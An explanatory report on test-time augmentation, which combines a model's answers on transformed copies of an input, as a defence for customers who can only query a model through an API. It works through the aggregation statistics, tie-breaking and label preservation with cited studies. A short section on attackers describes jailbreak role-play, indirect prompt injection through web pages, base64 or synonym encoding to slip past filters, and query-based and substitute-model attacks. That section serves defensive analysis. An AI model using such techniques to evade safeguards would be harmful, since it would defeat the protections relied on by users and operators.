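# Test-time augmentation as a defence for models accessed only through an API: limits and assumptions

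## A model that can only be queried, and the method of combining answers on transformed inputs

Test-time augmentation is a technique for getting a steadier answer from a machine learning model without changing the model. A program makes several altered versions of one input, such as different crops of a photograph or rewordings of a sentence, sends them all to the model, and combines the answers into one. "Test time" is the stage after training, when the model is given new inputs. The technique works entirely outside the model, so people can use it without access to the model's internals.

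Many companies that own large models sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends an input over the internet and receives an output. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its outputs, stay on the company's servers, where the customer can't access them. The customer also can't access the gradients, which measure how an output would change if a weight or an input value changed slightly. Most training methods use these gradients.

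*Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation* (Le, Paschali and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial systems for reading scans that give users probability scores or sometimes only a yes or no. A hospital that distrusts such a system on images from its new scanner, for example, cannot inspect or fix it, but can change the images it sends and decide how to use the outputs. In this report, the task model is the model behind the API, and the wrapper is the customer's own code around it.

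### What comes back from a query

APIs differ in how much they return. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) classified the image services of the time by their output. Clarifai's detector for indecent images returned a probability. Google Cloud Vision returned scores for some of the most likely classes, and the scores did not add up to one. Google Photos returned labels without scores.

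Language models return text, and OpenAI's *Create a model response* says callers can also request log probabilities, which measure how likely the model found each word or piece of a word. A developer's forum post, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces the error message that this request returns for GPT-5 series models that reason before they answer, so callers of those models get only the text. Callers also have little control over how the text is generated. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if the caller changes the settings that control randomness in word choice, which leaves the caller little to vary besides the input.

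### The methods this rules out

Customers who can only query a model cannot themselves retrain it on inputs like the ones it gets wrong, because they have neither the weights nor, usually, the training data. Some providers will run extra training (fine-tuning) for customers, but they can withdraw the service. OpenAI stopped accepting new organisations for fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it ended access for those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a company email that a customer quotes in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

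Adversarial training is unavailable for the same reason. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, count it among the few defences that have proven resilient. Only someone who can train the model can use it, because the developer must keep generating inputs that fool the model during training and add them to the training data with their correct labels. Le and colleagues note that two common ways of measuring a model's uncertainty are also unavailable: Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model many times with random parts of it switched off, and deep ensembles, which average several separately trained models.

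The remaining methods act while the model is in use. Some papers use "TTA" to mean test-time augmentation and others use it to mean test-time adaptation, as Song, Ojo and Curry (2026) point out in *Improving OOD Robustness via Background-Aware Test-Time-Augmentation*. Adaptation usually changes the model's parameters or internal state. For example, a well-known method called TENT adjusts the network's normalisation layers (which rescale the signals passing through it) to make its predictions on new, unlabelled data more confident. Augmentation changes only the input.

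Most adaptation methods therefore cannot be used through an API. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by the access they need. White-box methods use the model's weights and gradients. Gray-box methods can work without gradients but still need intermediate signals from inside the network. Black-box methods use only inputs and output probabilities. The paper proposes a black-box method in which a small model on the caller's computer supplies gradients, which the caller uses to learn a pattern to add to each image before sending it. This counts as adaptation because the pattern is fitted to the incoming data, even though the task model's weights never change. Plain test-time augmentation does not fit anything to incoming data.

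### Copies, queries, one answer

*Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (O'Brien, Ng and colleagues, 2024) gives the procedure in three steps, where *f* is the task model and *x* is the input.

The wrapper first makes copies of the input. An augmentation is a random transformation that turns *x* into a changed version *x′*. Given a set of *m* augmentations, M = {a₁, …, aₘ}, the wrapper draws one version from each to obtain the set M(x). One member of M is the identity transformation, I(x) = x, so the model's answer on the original input always contributes to the combined result. Le and colleagues also include the unaltered scan, which they number 0.

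The wrapper then sends every member of M(x) to the task model and collects the answers, f(M(x)). Zhang and colleagues stress that the cost grows in proportion to the number of versions, since N versions of an input take N calls to the API.

Finally an aggregation rule, G, turns the answers into a single prediction:

ŷ = G(f(M(x)))

The two usual rules are averaging and voting. To average, the wrapper takes the mean probability of each class over all the copies and picks the class with the highest mean, so the model has to return probabilities. To vote, the wrapper picks the class that the model named most often, which requires only labels. If the model answers in free text, the wrapper must first turn the text into a label. O'Brien and colleagues use a list that maps "1", "pos" and "positive" to the same class.

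Suppose a shop uses another company's model to sort product reviews into positive and negative. A buyer complains about a kettle, and the code wrapped around the model has a language model reword the complaint four times, giving five versions including the original.

| Version sent to the task model | Probability of "negative" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "I've owned cheap kettles before, but this one gives cheap a bad name." (untouched) | 0.40 | positive |
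| "Of all the cheap kettles I've had, this is the worst." | 0.66 | negative |
| "Cheap kettles are nothing new to me, and this is worse than the others." | 0.61 | negative |
| "This kettle is poor even for its price." | 0.58 | negative |
| "Even for a cheap kettle, this one is something else." | 0.47 | positive |

The model is wrong on the original alone, perhaps because of the joke. The average over the five versions is 2.72 / 5 = 0.544, so the wrapper answers "negative". A majority vote gives the same answer, three to two.

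Now suppose the model had made the same mistake on the original input with much more confidence, giving "negative" a score of only 0.10. The average drops to 2.42 / 5 = 0.484, so the wrapper answers "positive", but the vote is still three to two for "negative". The two rules now disagree only because the model is more confident in one wrong answer. If an API returns only labels, the developer can't average the scores and has to use the vote.

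The phrase "something else" in the last rewording could be read as praise. The wrapper here gives a copy whose meaning has changed the same weight as a faithful one, and it cannot distinguish the two.

Test-time augmentation comes from image recognition, where cropping, flipping or recolouring a picture seldom changes what it shows. Researchers have used it there to raise accuracy, cope with unfamiliar pictures and estimate uncertainty. It was applied to text later, which is harder because mechanical changes to a sentence are more likely to alter its meaning. O'Brien and colleagues credit Lu and colleagues with the first attempt, in 2022, which tested common word-level changes on a model that classifies online comments. The wrapper from O'Brien and colleagues has a language model rewrite the entire text. Test-time augmentation as a defence against attackers also began with images, and the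 earliest work O'Brien and colleagues list is from 2017. One form of this defence, randomized smoothing, makes the copies by adding random noise and takes the most frequent answer, which makes it possible to prove that small changes to the input cannot alter the result.

Much of the research only simulates the customer's situation. Both O'Brien and colleagues and Le and colleagues ran their own models with the weights frozen and used only the outputs. This setup reproduces the customer's lack of access to the weights well enough, but not everything else a customer lacks. In one version of O'Brien's method, for instance, the language model that does the rewriting sees sixteen examples from the task model's training data, which a customer of a closed API may not have.

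### Three sources of error under one word

All of this is called robustness. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) cites a broad definition, under which slight changes in circumstances should cause at most slight changes in the output, but warns that different communities' understandings of the term "overlap only a little". Which understanding applies matters a good deal to a developer with a wrapper.

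Some errors occur without an attacker, when the model receives an unaltered input that differs from its training data, called an out-of-distribution input. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) mentions sensor noise, image compression, weather and drift over time as causes. Song and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on formal film reviews that then has to judge casual tweets.

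An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that the model errs. Ilyas and colleagues define the attacker's task formally for images. Given an image *x*, a wrong class that the attacker wants and a limit ε, the attacker looks for an image *x′* that the model assigns to that class, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε. This condition means that no pixel value changes by as much as ε. If ε is small, a person looking at *x′* still sees the original picture.

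Tiny bounded changes of this sort are a poor model of natural variation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the examples of lighting, weather and camera defects, which can alter an image far more than any small ε allows. Fewer errors under one kind of change are therefore weak evidence of fewer errors under the other. Real attackers do not always keep their changes tiny either. Vassilev and colleagues report that people evaded a commercial phishing-page detector by cropping, masking or blurring images, much the same operations a wrapper might use to make its copies.

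Semantic attacks work through what a text means. For example, a user might persuade a chatbot to play a character who ignores the rules, or a web page might tell any AI assistant that reads it to do something its owner never asked for. These attacks need not be small or depend on any particular character or word. Vassilev and colleagues explain that language models are open to planted instructions because data and instructions reach them through the same channel. A wrapper that rewords inputs has difficulty stopping such attacks because a faithful paraphrase preserves the malicious instruction.

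The distinction between form and meaning is not always clear. The same taxonomy lists attacks that write a forbidden request in an encoding such as base64, or that replace "steal" with "pilfer" to avoid a filter. The request's meaning is harmful and its form gets it past the safeguards, so rewording it might undo only part of the attack.

### Where the attacker stands

Attackers also differ in what they can send and see. The most familiar attacker is a user of the developer's own product. Their inputs all pass through the wrapper, and they see only the combined answer. In the NIST taxonomy, attacks on language models from this position are direct prompting attacks.

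A third party who never uses the product can still attack by planting text in a document or on a web page for the product to read on a user's behalf. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. The victim is the user who asked for a summary of the page, and the attacker may never see the answer.

The developer's supplier sells to others too, so an attacker can open an account, query the same task model without the wrapper, and use its scores or labels to search for an input that fools it. The price of queries limits this attack, though not always by much. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that an attack of a million queries would cost 2,400 dollars at Clarifai's 2018 price of upwards of 2.40 dollars per thousand. An attacker without an account can train a substitute model and look for inputs that fool it, in the hope that they also fool the real one. An account holder who knows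 or guesses how the wrapper works can build a replica and test attacks on it, which is the first step towards an adaptive attack. The same person can combine several of these approaches.

So a developer thinking of building a wrapper needs to know when combining the answers corrects more errors than it introduces, and what must be true of the copies and the task model for that to happen. The developer also needs to know which errors will remain, and which attackers will succeed, however many copies the wrapper sends.

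## When averaging or voting corrects an answer

A wrapper leaves most of the task model's answers unchanged. A change is a correction if it makes a wrong answer right, and a corruption if it makes a right answer wrong. The gain in accuracy is the number of corrections minus the number of corruptions, so a small gain can come from a few changes or from many that nearly cancel out. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) found in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* that test-time augmentation can turn many correct predictions into incorrect ones even when overall accuracy rises. In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on pictures of tissue, each turned and mirrored into eight orientations, and found 1.6 corrections for every corruption.

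Averaging or voting corrects more answers than it corrupts when predictions on the augmented copies are right often enough and don't all go wrong together. The statistics behind this are fairly simple but easy to overinterpret.

### The average copy and the untouched input

One way to score an answer is to square the difference between 1 and the probability the model gives the right class. A copy for which that probability is 0.40 has a loss of 0.36. This loss is convex (its graph curves upwards), so by Jensen's inequality the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. A wrapper that averages probabilities therefore does at least as well on this score as its copies do on average.

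For squared loss, an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994 gives the exact size of the improvement. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, set it out for *m* predictions p₁, …, pₘ with mean p̄ and correct value *y*:

(p̄ − y)² = (1/m) Σ (pᵢ − y)² − (1/m) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The last term measures how much the copies disagree. In the kettle example, the model scored the right label at 0.40, 0.66, 0.61, 0.58 and 0.47 across the five versions of the complaint. Their average loss is 0.217. Subtracting their disagreement, 0.009, gives a loss of 0.208 for the averaged answer.

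But a customer who switches the wrapper off gets the answer on the untouched input, not the average copy. That answer may well be better than the averaged one, because an augmentation can damage an input or make it unlike anything the model learned from. Say the model had given the original complaint 0.80 and the four rewordings the same scores as before. The averaged answer would then have a loss of 0.141, which is lower than the average copy's 0.153, as it must be, but higher than the untouched input's 0.04.

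Averaging can also change a right answer to a wrong one. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.60 on the original and 0.45 on each of four poor rewordings, the average is 0.48 and the label flips. Le and colleagues guard against this by mixing the combined result with the model's answer on the unaltered scan. This limits the effect of bad copies but doesn't guarantee that a right answer is kept.

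Like squared loss, log loss (the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability) is convex, so the inequality holds for it too. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) uses the gap between the inequality's two sides to measure disagreement among the models in an ensemble. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (Narayanan, 2013) derives an approximate version of the identity for any twice-differentiable loss, in which the ensemble's performance is roughly that of its average member, adjusted by a diversity term.

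The convexity argument does not apply to accuracy, which is what most developers care about. Accuracy counts an answer as right or wrong regardless of the margin, and this all-or-nothing loss is not convex. Averaging is therefore not guaranteed to match even the average accuracy of the individual copies. Suppose there are two classes, and four copies give the right class a probability of 0.55 while the fifth gives it 0.10. Four of the five copies are right, but the average probability is 0.46, so the combined answer is wrong.

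### Correlated errors set a floor

*Understanding Test-Time Augmentation* (Kimura, 2024) applies this reasoning to transformed copies of an input. Its first theorem assumes that the loss is squared error and that the copies include the untouched input. The expected error of the averaged answer is then no greater than the average expected error of the answers to the individual copies. The proof uses the same convexity argument and would work without the untouched input. The introduction calls the upper bound "the average error of an original model", which a reader could easily mistake for the error on original inputs.

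A second theorem also assumes that the copies' errors average out to zero and are uncorrelated with each other. With m copies, the expected error then falls to exactly 1/m of the average, so five copies cut it to a fifth. Kimura explains that such a large reduction is not to be expected, because the same model answers every copy and the correlations between errors will be very high.

A short calculation from Kimura's error formula shows what correlation costs. Suppose each of *m* answers varies around the truth with variance s², and any two of them have correlation *r*. Squaring the average error gives m² products, which have to be divided by m². In *m* of them a copy's error multiplies itself, contributing s² each. The other m(m − 1) pair two different copies and contribute r·s² each. The variance of the mean is therefore

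r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/m

More queries shrink only the second part. The first part is a floor.

| Correlation *r* | 1 copy | 5 copies | 20 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.905 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The figures are multiples of s². At a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of copies reduces variance no more than averaging two independent ones would. In general, the limit at a correlation of r is equivalent to 1/r independent copies. At 0.9, using twenty copies instead of five costs four times as much and removes less than 2% of the remaining variance.

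Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the errors average out to zero. If the model has the same bias *b* on every copy, the expected squared error increases by b², and averaging doesn't reduce that part.

Some copies may increase the combined error. Kimura simulated sets of errors with a chosen correlation and checked whether dropping one copy would leave the combined error the same or lower. It did so in about 38% of trials at a correlation of 0.33 and about 49% at 0.99, so with near-duplicate copies an extra query failed to reduce the error about half the time. The simulation used only 100 trials and artificial errors.

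### Five votes

Labels can't be averaged, so voting needs its own calculation. Take two classes and five copies, each of which is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The vote is right if at least three copies are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

With five copies, voting therefore raises 60% accuracy per copy to 68.3% but lowers 40% to 31.7%, because it amplifies whatever tendency the copies already have. With eleven copies, the two results are 75.3% and 24.7%.

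*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as a language model gives more independent answers to the same prompt, the probability that the right answer gets more votes than a given wrong one approaches 1 if the right answer is more likely, and 0 if it is less likely. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one therefore doesn't need a majority. An answer that comes up 40% of the time will eventually win if the other 60% is spread evenly over six wrong answers.

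If the five copies are fully correlated, they are always right or wrong together, and voting leaves accuracy at 60%. If they all repeat a single answer half the time and answer independently the other half, the correlation is 0.5 and voting raises accuracy to 64.1%.

Using a test-set accuracy in this calculation can mislead, because a model that scores 60% over a thousand inputs is hardly ever 60% likely to be right on each of them. Suppose it answers reworded copies correctly 80% of the time for half the inputs and 40% of the time for the other half. Taking five votes raises accuracy on the easier half to 94.2% and lowers it on the harder half to 31.7%, for an overall accuracy of 63.0%. The gain is 3 points, compared with 8.3 in the calculation that used 60% for every input. These differences in difficulty are also one source of the correlation, since an input that is hard in one wording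 tends to be hard in the others.

### Accuracy, disagreement and the tied vote

Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, use an image generator to redraw a picture, then combine the model's outputs on the original and redrawn versions. They begin with a thought experiment in which each view is wrong independently with probability ε, so all *m* views are wrong with probability εᵐ. With five views and ε = 0.4, that probability is 1%, but a majority vote fails whenever three or more views are wrong, which happens 31.7% of the time. Only a rule that could recognise the right answer among the five would reduce the error rate to 1%.

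Their formal result concerns two views and two classes, coded −1 and +1. Call the model's answer on the original *f*, its answer on the augmented view *f*ₐ and the truth *y*. The combined answer is the average (f + fₐ)/2, and the risk R is a quarter of the expected squared distance from *y*. When the prediction is −1 or +1, this equals the ordinary error rate. They prove that

R(combined) − R(f) = ¼(E[f·y] − E[fₐ·y]) + ⅛(E[f·fₐ] − 1)

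Here E means the average over inputs. The first term compares the accuracy of the two views. The second is negative if the views ever disagree, so diversity lowers the risk. If the original is wrong with probability *e*, the augmented view is wrong with probability eₐ, and the two disagree with probability *d*, the change in risk is (eₐ − e)/2 − d/4. Two equally accurate views would therefore seem better than one, as long as they sometimes disagree.

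The trouble is the tie. When the views disagree, the average is 0, which is not one of the classes, and the formula scores it as a quarter of an error. A real wrapper has to give an answer. If it tosses a coin, it is wrong half the time, so each tie costs half an error. That adds d/4 to the risk and cancels the diversity term exactly, which leaves

(eₐ − e)/2

Suppose each of two views is wrong on 20% of inputs and both are wrong on 10%, so they disagree on 20%. By the formula, the risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if the wrapper breaks ties with a coin flip, it is wrong on the 10% where both views fail and on half of the 20% where they disagree, so its error rate stays at 20%. If it always breaks ties in favour of the original, the second query changes nothing. With labels alone, a two-view vote therefore helps only if the augmented view is more accurate than the original. Gaining from disagreement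 requires a third vote, or probabilities that show which view is more confident.

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, queried Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models through Amazon's cloud service, broke ties at random, and in their main comparison tried two, four or six copies. On a 400-question multilingual test, repeating the unaltered question worked best with two calls, and accuracy rose from 79.75% to 81.00%. Two votes with random tie-breaks have the same expected accuracy as one call, however many options there are, so the five extra correct answers were probably luck. With two paraphrases, accuracy on a test with images rose from 66.08% to 68.09%, which voting can't explain either. The model may have found the paraphrases easier than the originals, or this may also have been luck.

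Most of the experiments by Bai and colleagues average the model's internal representations of the images, which an API that returns only answers doesn't supply. One experiment instead uses voting, on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, answered by an open model called LLaVA. Accuracy was 78.8% on the original pictures, 79.6% with two redrawn views added and 81.1% with four. Including the original gives three or five votes per question, so no ties arise.

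Kozodoi and colleagues found that more disagreement among the copies' answers doesn't always bring a larger gain in accuracy. When they added spelling errors to questions, the answers disagreed on 37.8% of questions, against 27.4% for paraphrases. Yet the misspelled copies improved accuracy over a single call by 1.2 points, and the paraphrases by 1.8. In the formula's terms, the spelling errors increased *d* but probably also eₐ.

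### Four ways to combine the answers

A developer who has the probabilities can combine the predictions in several ways besides taking the mean probability. One is to average the logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. For two classes, this amounts to averaging the log odds. Another is to take the maximum, which means using the most confident prediction. The last is to discard the probabilities and take a vote.

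Take a two-class case in which the right class gets 0.45 on four copies and 0.90 on the fifth.

| Rule | Result for the right class | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | (4 × 0.45 + 0.90) / 5 = 0.54 | right |
| Mean logit | 0.57 after conversion back to a probability | right |
| Maximum | 0.90, from the fifth copy | right |
| Majority vote | 1 vote against 4 | wrong |

The vote is wrong here because four low-confidence errors outnumber one high-confidence correct answer. The earlier case, with four copies at 0.55 and one at 0.10, is the exact reverse, so the vote is right and the other three rules are wrong. The better rule depends on whether the model tends to be more confident when it is correct.

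The mean probability and the mean logit can also disagree. One copy out of five can change the mean probability by at most 0.2, but its effect on the mean logit has no limit. With two classes, if four copies give the right class 0.35 and the fifth gives it 0.999, the mean probability is 0.48 and the mean logit converts to a probability of 0.71. With more classes, voting, mean probability and mean logit can each pick a different class, as Li, Cheng and Gu (2026) show in *StableTTA* with three constructed sets of logits.

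There is a theoretical case for averaging logits. Wood and colleagues complain that people often cite the 1994 identity as the reason all ensembles work, when it covers only squared loss with a plain average. The identity has an exact counterpart for log loss if the ensemble combines probabilities by their normalised geometric mean, which is what averaging logits produces. If an API returns a probability for every class but no logits, the wrapper can average the logarithms of the probabilities and rescale.

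The choice between the two means seems to matter little in practice. Chen and colleagues found that the average gains from the two differed by no more than 0.01 percentage points. Weighting each copy by its confidence did slightly worse, and the gain from majority voting was about 30% smaller.

Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, compared rules for combining outputs from augmented copies of an input, using a small model that answers questions about images. Over nine benchmarks, the average score was 43.8 without augmentation, 45.6 with the maximum, 46.6 with a vote and 47.9 with the mean. The gains are inflated because the model scored zero on two benchmarks without augmentation, but excluding those two leaves the order unchanged (56.3, 57.3, 58.2 and 59.0). The method combines the copies at every token (a word or piece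 of a word). It therefore needs token probabilities at each step, so few API customers could reproduce it.

### When only labels or free text come back

Voting is the only one of the four rules that works on labels alone. An odd number of copies prevents ties when there are only two classes, but ties can still occur with three or more, so the wrapper needs a fixed policy for breaking them. The wrapper can also give the untouched input extra votes, or overrule its label only when, say, four out of five copies agree on a different one. Either policy prevents some corruptions but also blocks some corrections. Other rules learn a weight for each copy, but they need labelled examples.

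Before the wrapper can count free-text answers, it has to identify which ones are the same. Kozodoi and colleagues told the model to put its final answer between markers. For multiple-choice questions, they compared letters. For mathematics, they compared tidied-up formulas as text, then used algebra software to catch equal answers written differently, such as 1/2 and 0.5.

A majority vote can fail even when the sampled answers are good, if the rule for matching them is bad. When Kaya and colleagues took a majority vote over eight sampled answers on a test about science diagrams, the score fell from 68.5 to 3.1. When the model instead picked one answer from eight candidates, it scored 69.2. The candidates were evidently fine, so the most likely cause of the drop is the way the vote extracted and compared them.

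Votes cannot be counted for a summary or a letter, since no two copies will produce the same text. The wrapper instead needs a judge, usually another call to a language model, which either selects one candidate or merges them all. In the comparison by Kaya and colleagues, selection averaged 42.8 over the nine benchmarks, merging averaged 43.9, and a single answer averaged 43.8. The judge can also make mistakes, and adding copies does not average those out.

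### Two cases with no effect

If an augmentation never changes a model's answer, the augmented copies add nothing. Chen and colleagues tested a network designed to give the same predictions in all eight orientations, and its average gain was 0.00 points.

The other models in the study show that test-time augmentation gains little when the answers are stable, even if the network's internal representations shift. Models trained on tissue images had internal representations that shifted about as much under rotation as those of general-purpose models. Their answers flipped less often because most images lay further from the decision boundary, the line at which the model switches from one class to another. On the hardest dataset, copies of the same image fell on both sides of that boundary for 9.9% of images with the tissue models, which gained 0.50 points, and for 33.9% with the general-purpose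 models, which gained 1.98.

A customer can use an API to count how often the combined answer differs from the original one, without labelled data. The gain in accuracy can't exceed that share, because a wrapper can't correct more answers than it changes. For Chen and colleagues' tissue models, the combined answer matched the original 97.0% of the time, so accuracy could rise by at most 3 percentage points. The researchers could predict fairly well which answers would change, based on how uncertain the model was on the original image, but they could predict barely better than chance whether a change would be a correction or a corruption.

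In the other case, all the copies share the same error. If the model gives the right class a probability of 0.10 on every version of an input, the mean, the maximum and the vote all return the same wrong answer, and adding more copies doesn't help. An API user can't distinguish this from an invariant model that is right, because all five copies agree in both cases. Kozodoi and colleagues warn that voting can amplify confident mistakes in this way, and advise against treating the combined answer as a calibrated measure of confidence where the stakes are high.

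## What the transformations must preserve

A wrapper that averages or takes a plain vote counts every transformed copy equally, even an ambiguous one like the last rewording in the kettle example. This relies on five assumptions:

- The correct answer is the same for the copy as for the original.
- The task model classifies the copy about as accurately as the original.
- The copies differ enough for the model to make different errors on them.
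- The augmentation does not push answers towards particular classes.
- The same set of augmentations suits every class.

### Copies whose correct answer has changed

An augmentation is label-preserving if it leaves the correct answer unchanged. Whether it does depends on the task. Mirroring a photograph of a dog preserves the label "dog", but mirroring a "turn left" sign changes the label to "turn right". Few augmentations are guaranteed to preserve the label, so *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023) uses "safety" to mean the probability that an augmentation does so.

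Random crops, a common transformation, can cut out the object being classified. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, studied a standard procedure that makes 64 random crops and flips of each image, with crops as small as 8% of the picture. Some of these show only background, but CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, can still give a confident answer for them.

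Many methods keep only the copies with the most confident predictions, in the hope of removing the bad ones. Sukumar and Thayasiyam tested this on images where the averaged answer was wrong but at least one copy gave the right one. Ranking the copies by confidence put the right ones above the wrong ones no more often than chance would. Keeping the most confident copies gave the right answer for 20.15% of these images, compared with 17.17% for a random selection and 84.03% for a selection that used the correct answers.

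A wrapper that makes the crops can rank the copies by crop size as well as confidence. This raised average accuracy over 15 datasets from 63.2% with confidence alone to 64.2%, although the combined rule had two settings tuned on labelled images and the confidence rule had none.

### Copies the model cannot classify

A model sometimes misclassifies a transformed copy even though a person can see that the label still applies. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, trained four types of classifier on unaltered medical images, then averaged their predictions over 50 copies of each test image, altered by flips, small rotations, crops and colour changes. Accuracy fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. In the worst case, ResNet-18 dropped from 87.0% to 55.4% on tissue images.

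Replacing the original image with one altered copy lowered accuracy by up to 43 points, and using 100 copies recovered only part of the loss. This suggests that the copies share an error, which Medeiros attributes mainly to the networks' normalisation layers, because they use statistics from the unaltered training images. Including the original image alongside a single altered copy cut one network's accuracy loss from 37.0 points to 8.6, but with ten or more copies, the altered images again outweighed the original in the average.

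These images were only 28 pixels square, so a slight rotation changes a large share of the pixels. The losses would probably be smaller on full-size photographs. Chen and colleagues saw small gains on tissue images, but they used only quarter turns and flips, which move pixels without blending them.

Spelling mistakes can have a similar effect on language models. Kozodoi and colleagues found that misspelled copies helped the two smaller Claude 4.5 models on a multilingual test but lowered the accuracy of the largest, Opus, from 88.25% to 87.00%. On their test with images, altering the picture and paraphrasing the question each helped, but doing both to every copy left accuracy a point below that of a single call. Each loss is only four or five questions out of about 400, so both may be due to chance.

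### Copies that are too similar

Li and colleagues consider flips and random crops unnecessary because they barely affect the models tested. Stronger changes produce more varied errors but are more likely to destroy information the model needs. O'Brien and colleagues describe this trade-off for word substitution, where replacing more words makes the copies more diverse but also more likely to lose the original meaning.

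The risk that a transformation changes the correct label matters more at test time than in training, where augmentation is also common, because a bad copy may be one of five votes, while a mislabelled training example is one among thousands. Bai and colleagues make a similar point about degraded images.

### Roses, bougainvilleas and the effect of crops

Shanmugam and colleagues studied how the same augmentations can help some classes and harm others. They tested four image networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on Flowers-102, which has 102 kinds of flower. Their standard set has 30 copies of each image, one for every combination of two orientations (original and mirrored), five crops (the centre and each corner) and three zoom levels (none, 4% and 10%). An expanded set has 128 copies, eight from on-or-off changes and 120 from twelve adjustable changes at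 ten strengths each.

Averaging over the 30 copies raised accuracy on ImageNet for all four networks, by between 1.1 and 2.8 points. But for ResNet-18, a little over a third of the labels that changed became wrong. Its net gain was 1.65 points, which implies that averaging corrected the labels of roughly 3.5% of all images and introduced errors in nearly 2%.

Many of the changed answers on ImageNet arose because the dataset gives each photograph one label, even when it contains several objects, such as a table lamp and its lamp shade, or a piano and a trombone. Cropping or zooming in cuts away parts of a large central object, while a small or off-centre object can fill more of the frame, so the average shifts towards the smaller object. This shift can correct the answer if the label names the smaller object, or make it wrong if the label names the larger one, as in a photograph labelled "palace"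 for which the answer changed to "dome".

Zooming also removes information about size. Leatherback turtles differ from terrapins partly in size, so enlarging the picture makes them harder to tell apart. A close crop of an Egyptian cat showed mostly fur, and the network classified it as a tabby.

Some of these corruptions are arguably not errors, since the palace does have a dome. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, measured how much this matters for crops used in training. Strong cropping lowered accuracy by more than 4 points on 83 ImageNet classes under the original labels, but on only 37 when any label that fitted the picture counted as correct.

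Some of the harm was real, because a tight crop of a car can look like a picture of a wheel, and the network learned to answer "car" for wheels. API customers usually can't find out which crops the supplier used in training, so the task model may already have such a bias before the wrapper adds its own.

The flower photographs don't have several competing labels, but a crop can leave out the feature that identifies the flower. Bougainvilleas lost the most from averaging, probably because their distinguishing feature is a small white stamen that many crops miss. Roses gained the most. The network often confused them with flowers of a similar colour or shape, and a crop still shows the petal texture that sets roses apart.

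Classes that are equally hard to classify can also benefit differently. ResNet-50, a larger network, was about as accurate on primulas as on sword lilies, but only primulas benefited from augmentation. Shanmugam and colleagues suggest this is because the primula photographs are more alike in texture, scale and colour. They based their explanations on looking at the pictures and did not test them by, for example, hiding the stamens to see whether the network then failed.

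### Learning how much each copy should count

Their remedy is to replace the plain average with learned weights. Let A be a table of the model's raw scores (logits), with a row for each of the M copies and a column for each class. The simpler version has one weight θₘ for each augmentation, and the score for class *c* is

score(c) = Σₘ θₘ · Aₘ,c

The other version has a separate weight for every combination of augmentation and class:

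score(c) = Σₘ Θₘ,c · Aₘ,c

In both cases the wrapper picks the class with the highest score. With per-class weights, a corner crop can count for less in the bougainvillea score than in the rose score. The weights can't be negative, and gradient descent on labelled images sets them to minimise the log loss. Fitting them doesn't require the task model's gradients, so a customer can do it if the API returns a score for every class.

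Per-class weights need much more data than per-augmentation weights. With 30 augmented copies and 1,000 classes, there are 30,000 weights to learn instead of 30. Shanmugam and colleagues used held-out images to choose between the two, which led them to per-class weights on Flowers-102 and per-augmentation weights on ImageNet, where they had only about 25 labelled images per class.

| Dataset and network | Copies | Original accuracy (%) | Plain mean (%) | Learned weights (%) |
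|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102, MobileNetV2 | 30 | 90.28 | 90.47 | 92.62 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 30 | 75.78 | 76.91 | 76.75 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 128 | 75.53 | 75.87 | 76.36 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs), 7-layer network | 128 | 74.37 | 73.41 | 73.18 |

The first row shows the largest gain over a plain mean. On ImageNet with the standard copies, the plain mean was as good as learned weights or slightly better for three of the four networks. On CIFAR-100, the expanded set lowered accuracy, and learned weights did not recover the loss. Learned weights can still save money. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, only 37 of the 128 augmentations had a weight above zero, so a customer could skip the other 91 queries.

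The method assumes that the labelled images resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. Shanmugam and colleagues took theirs from the same test sets, using half of each to fit the weights and choose between the two versions. Customers who label a sample of their own traffic can meet this condition at first, but their traffic may later change.

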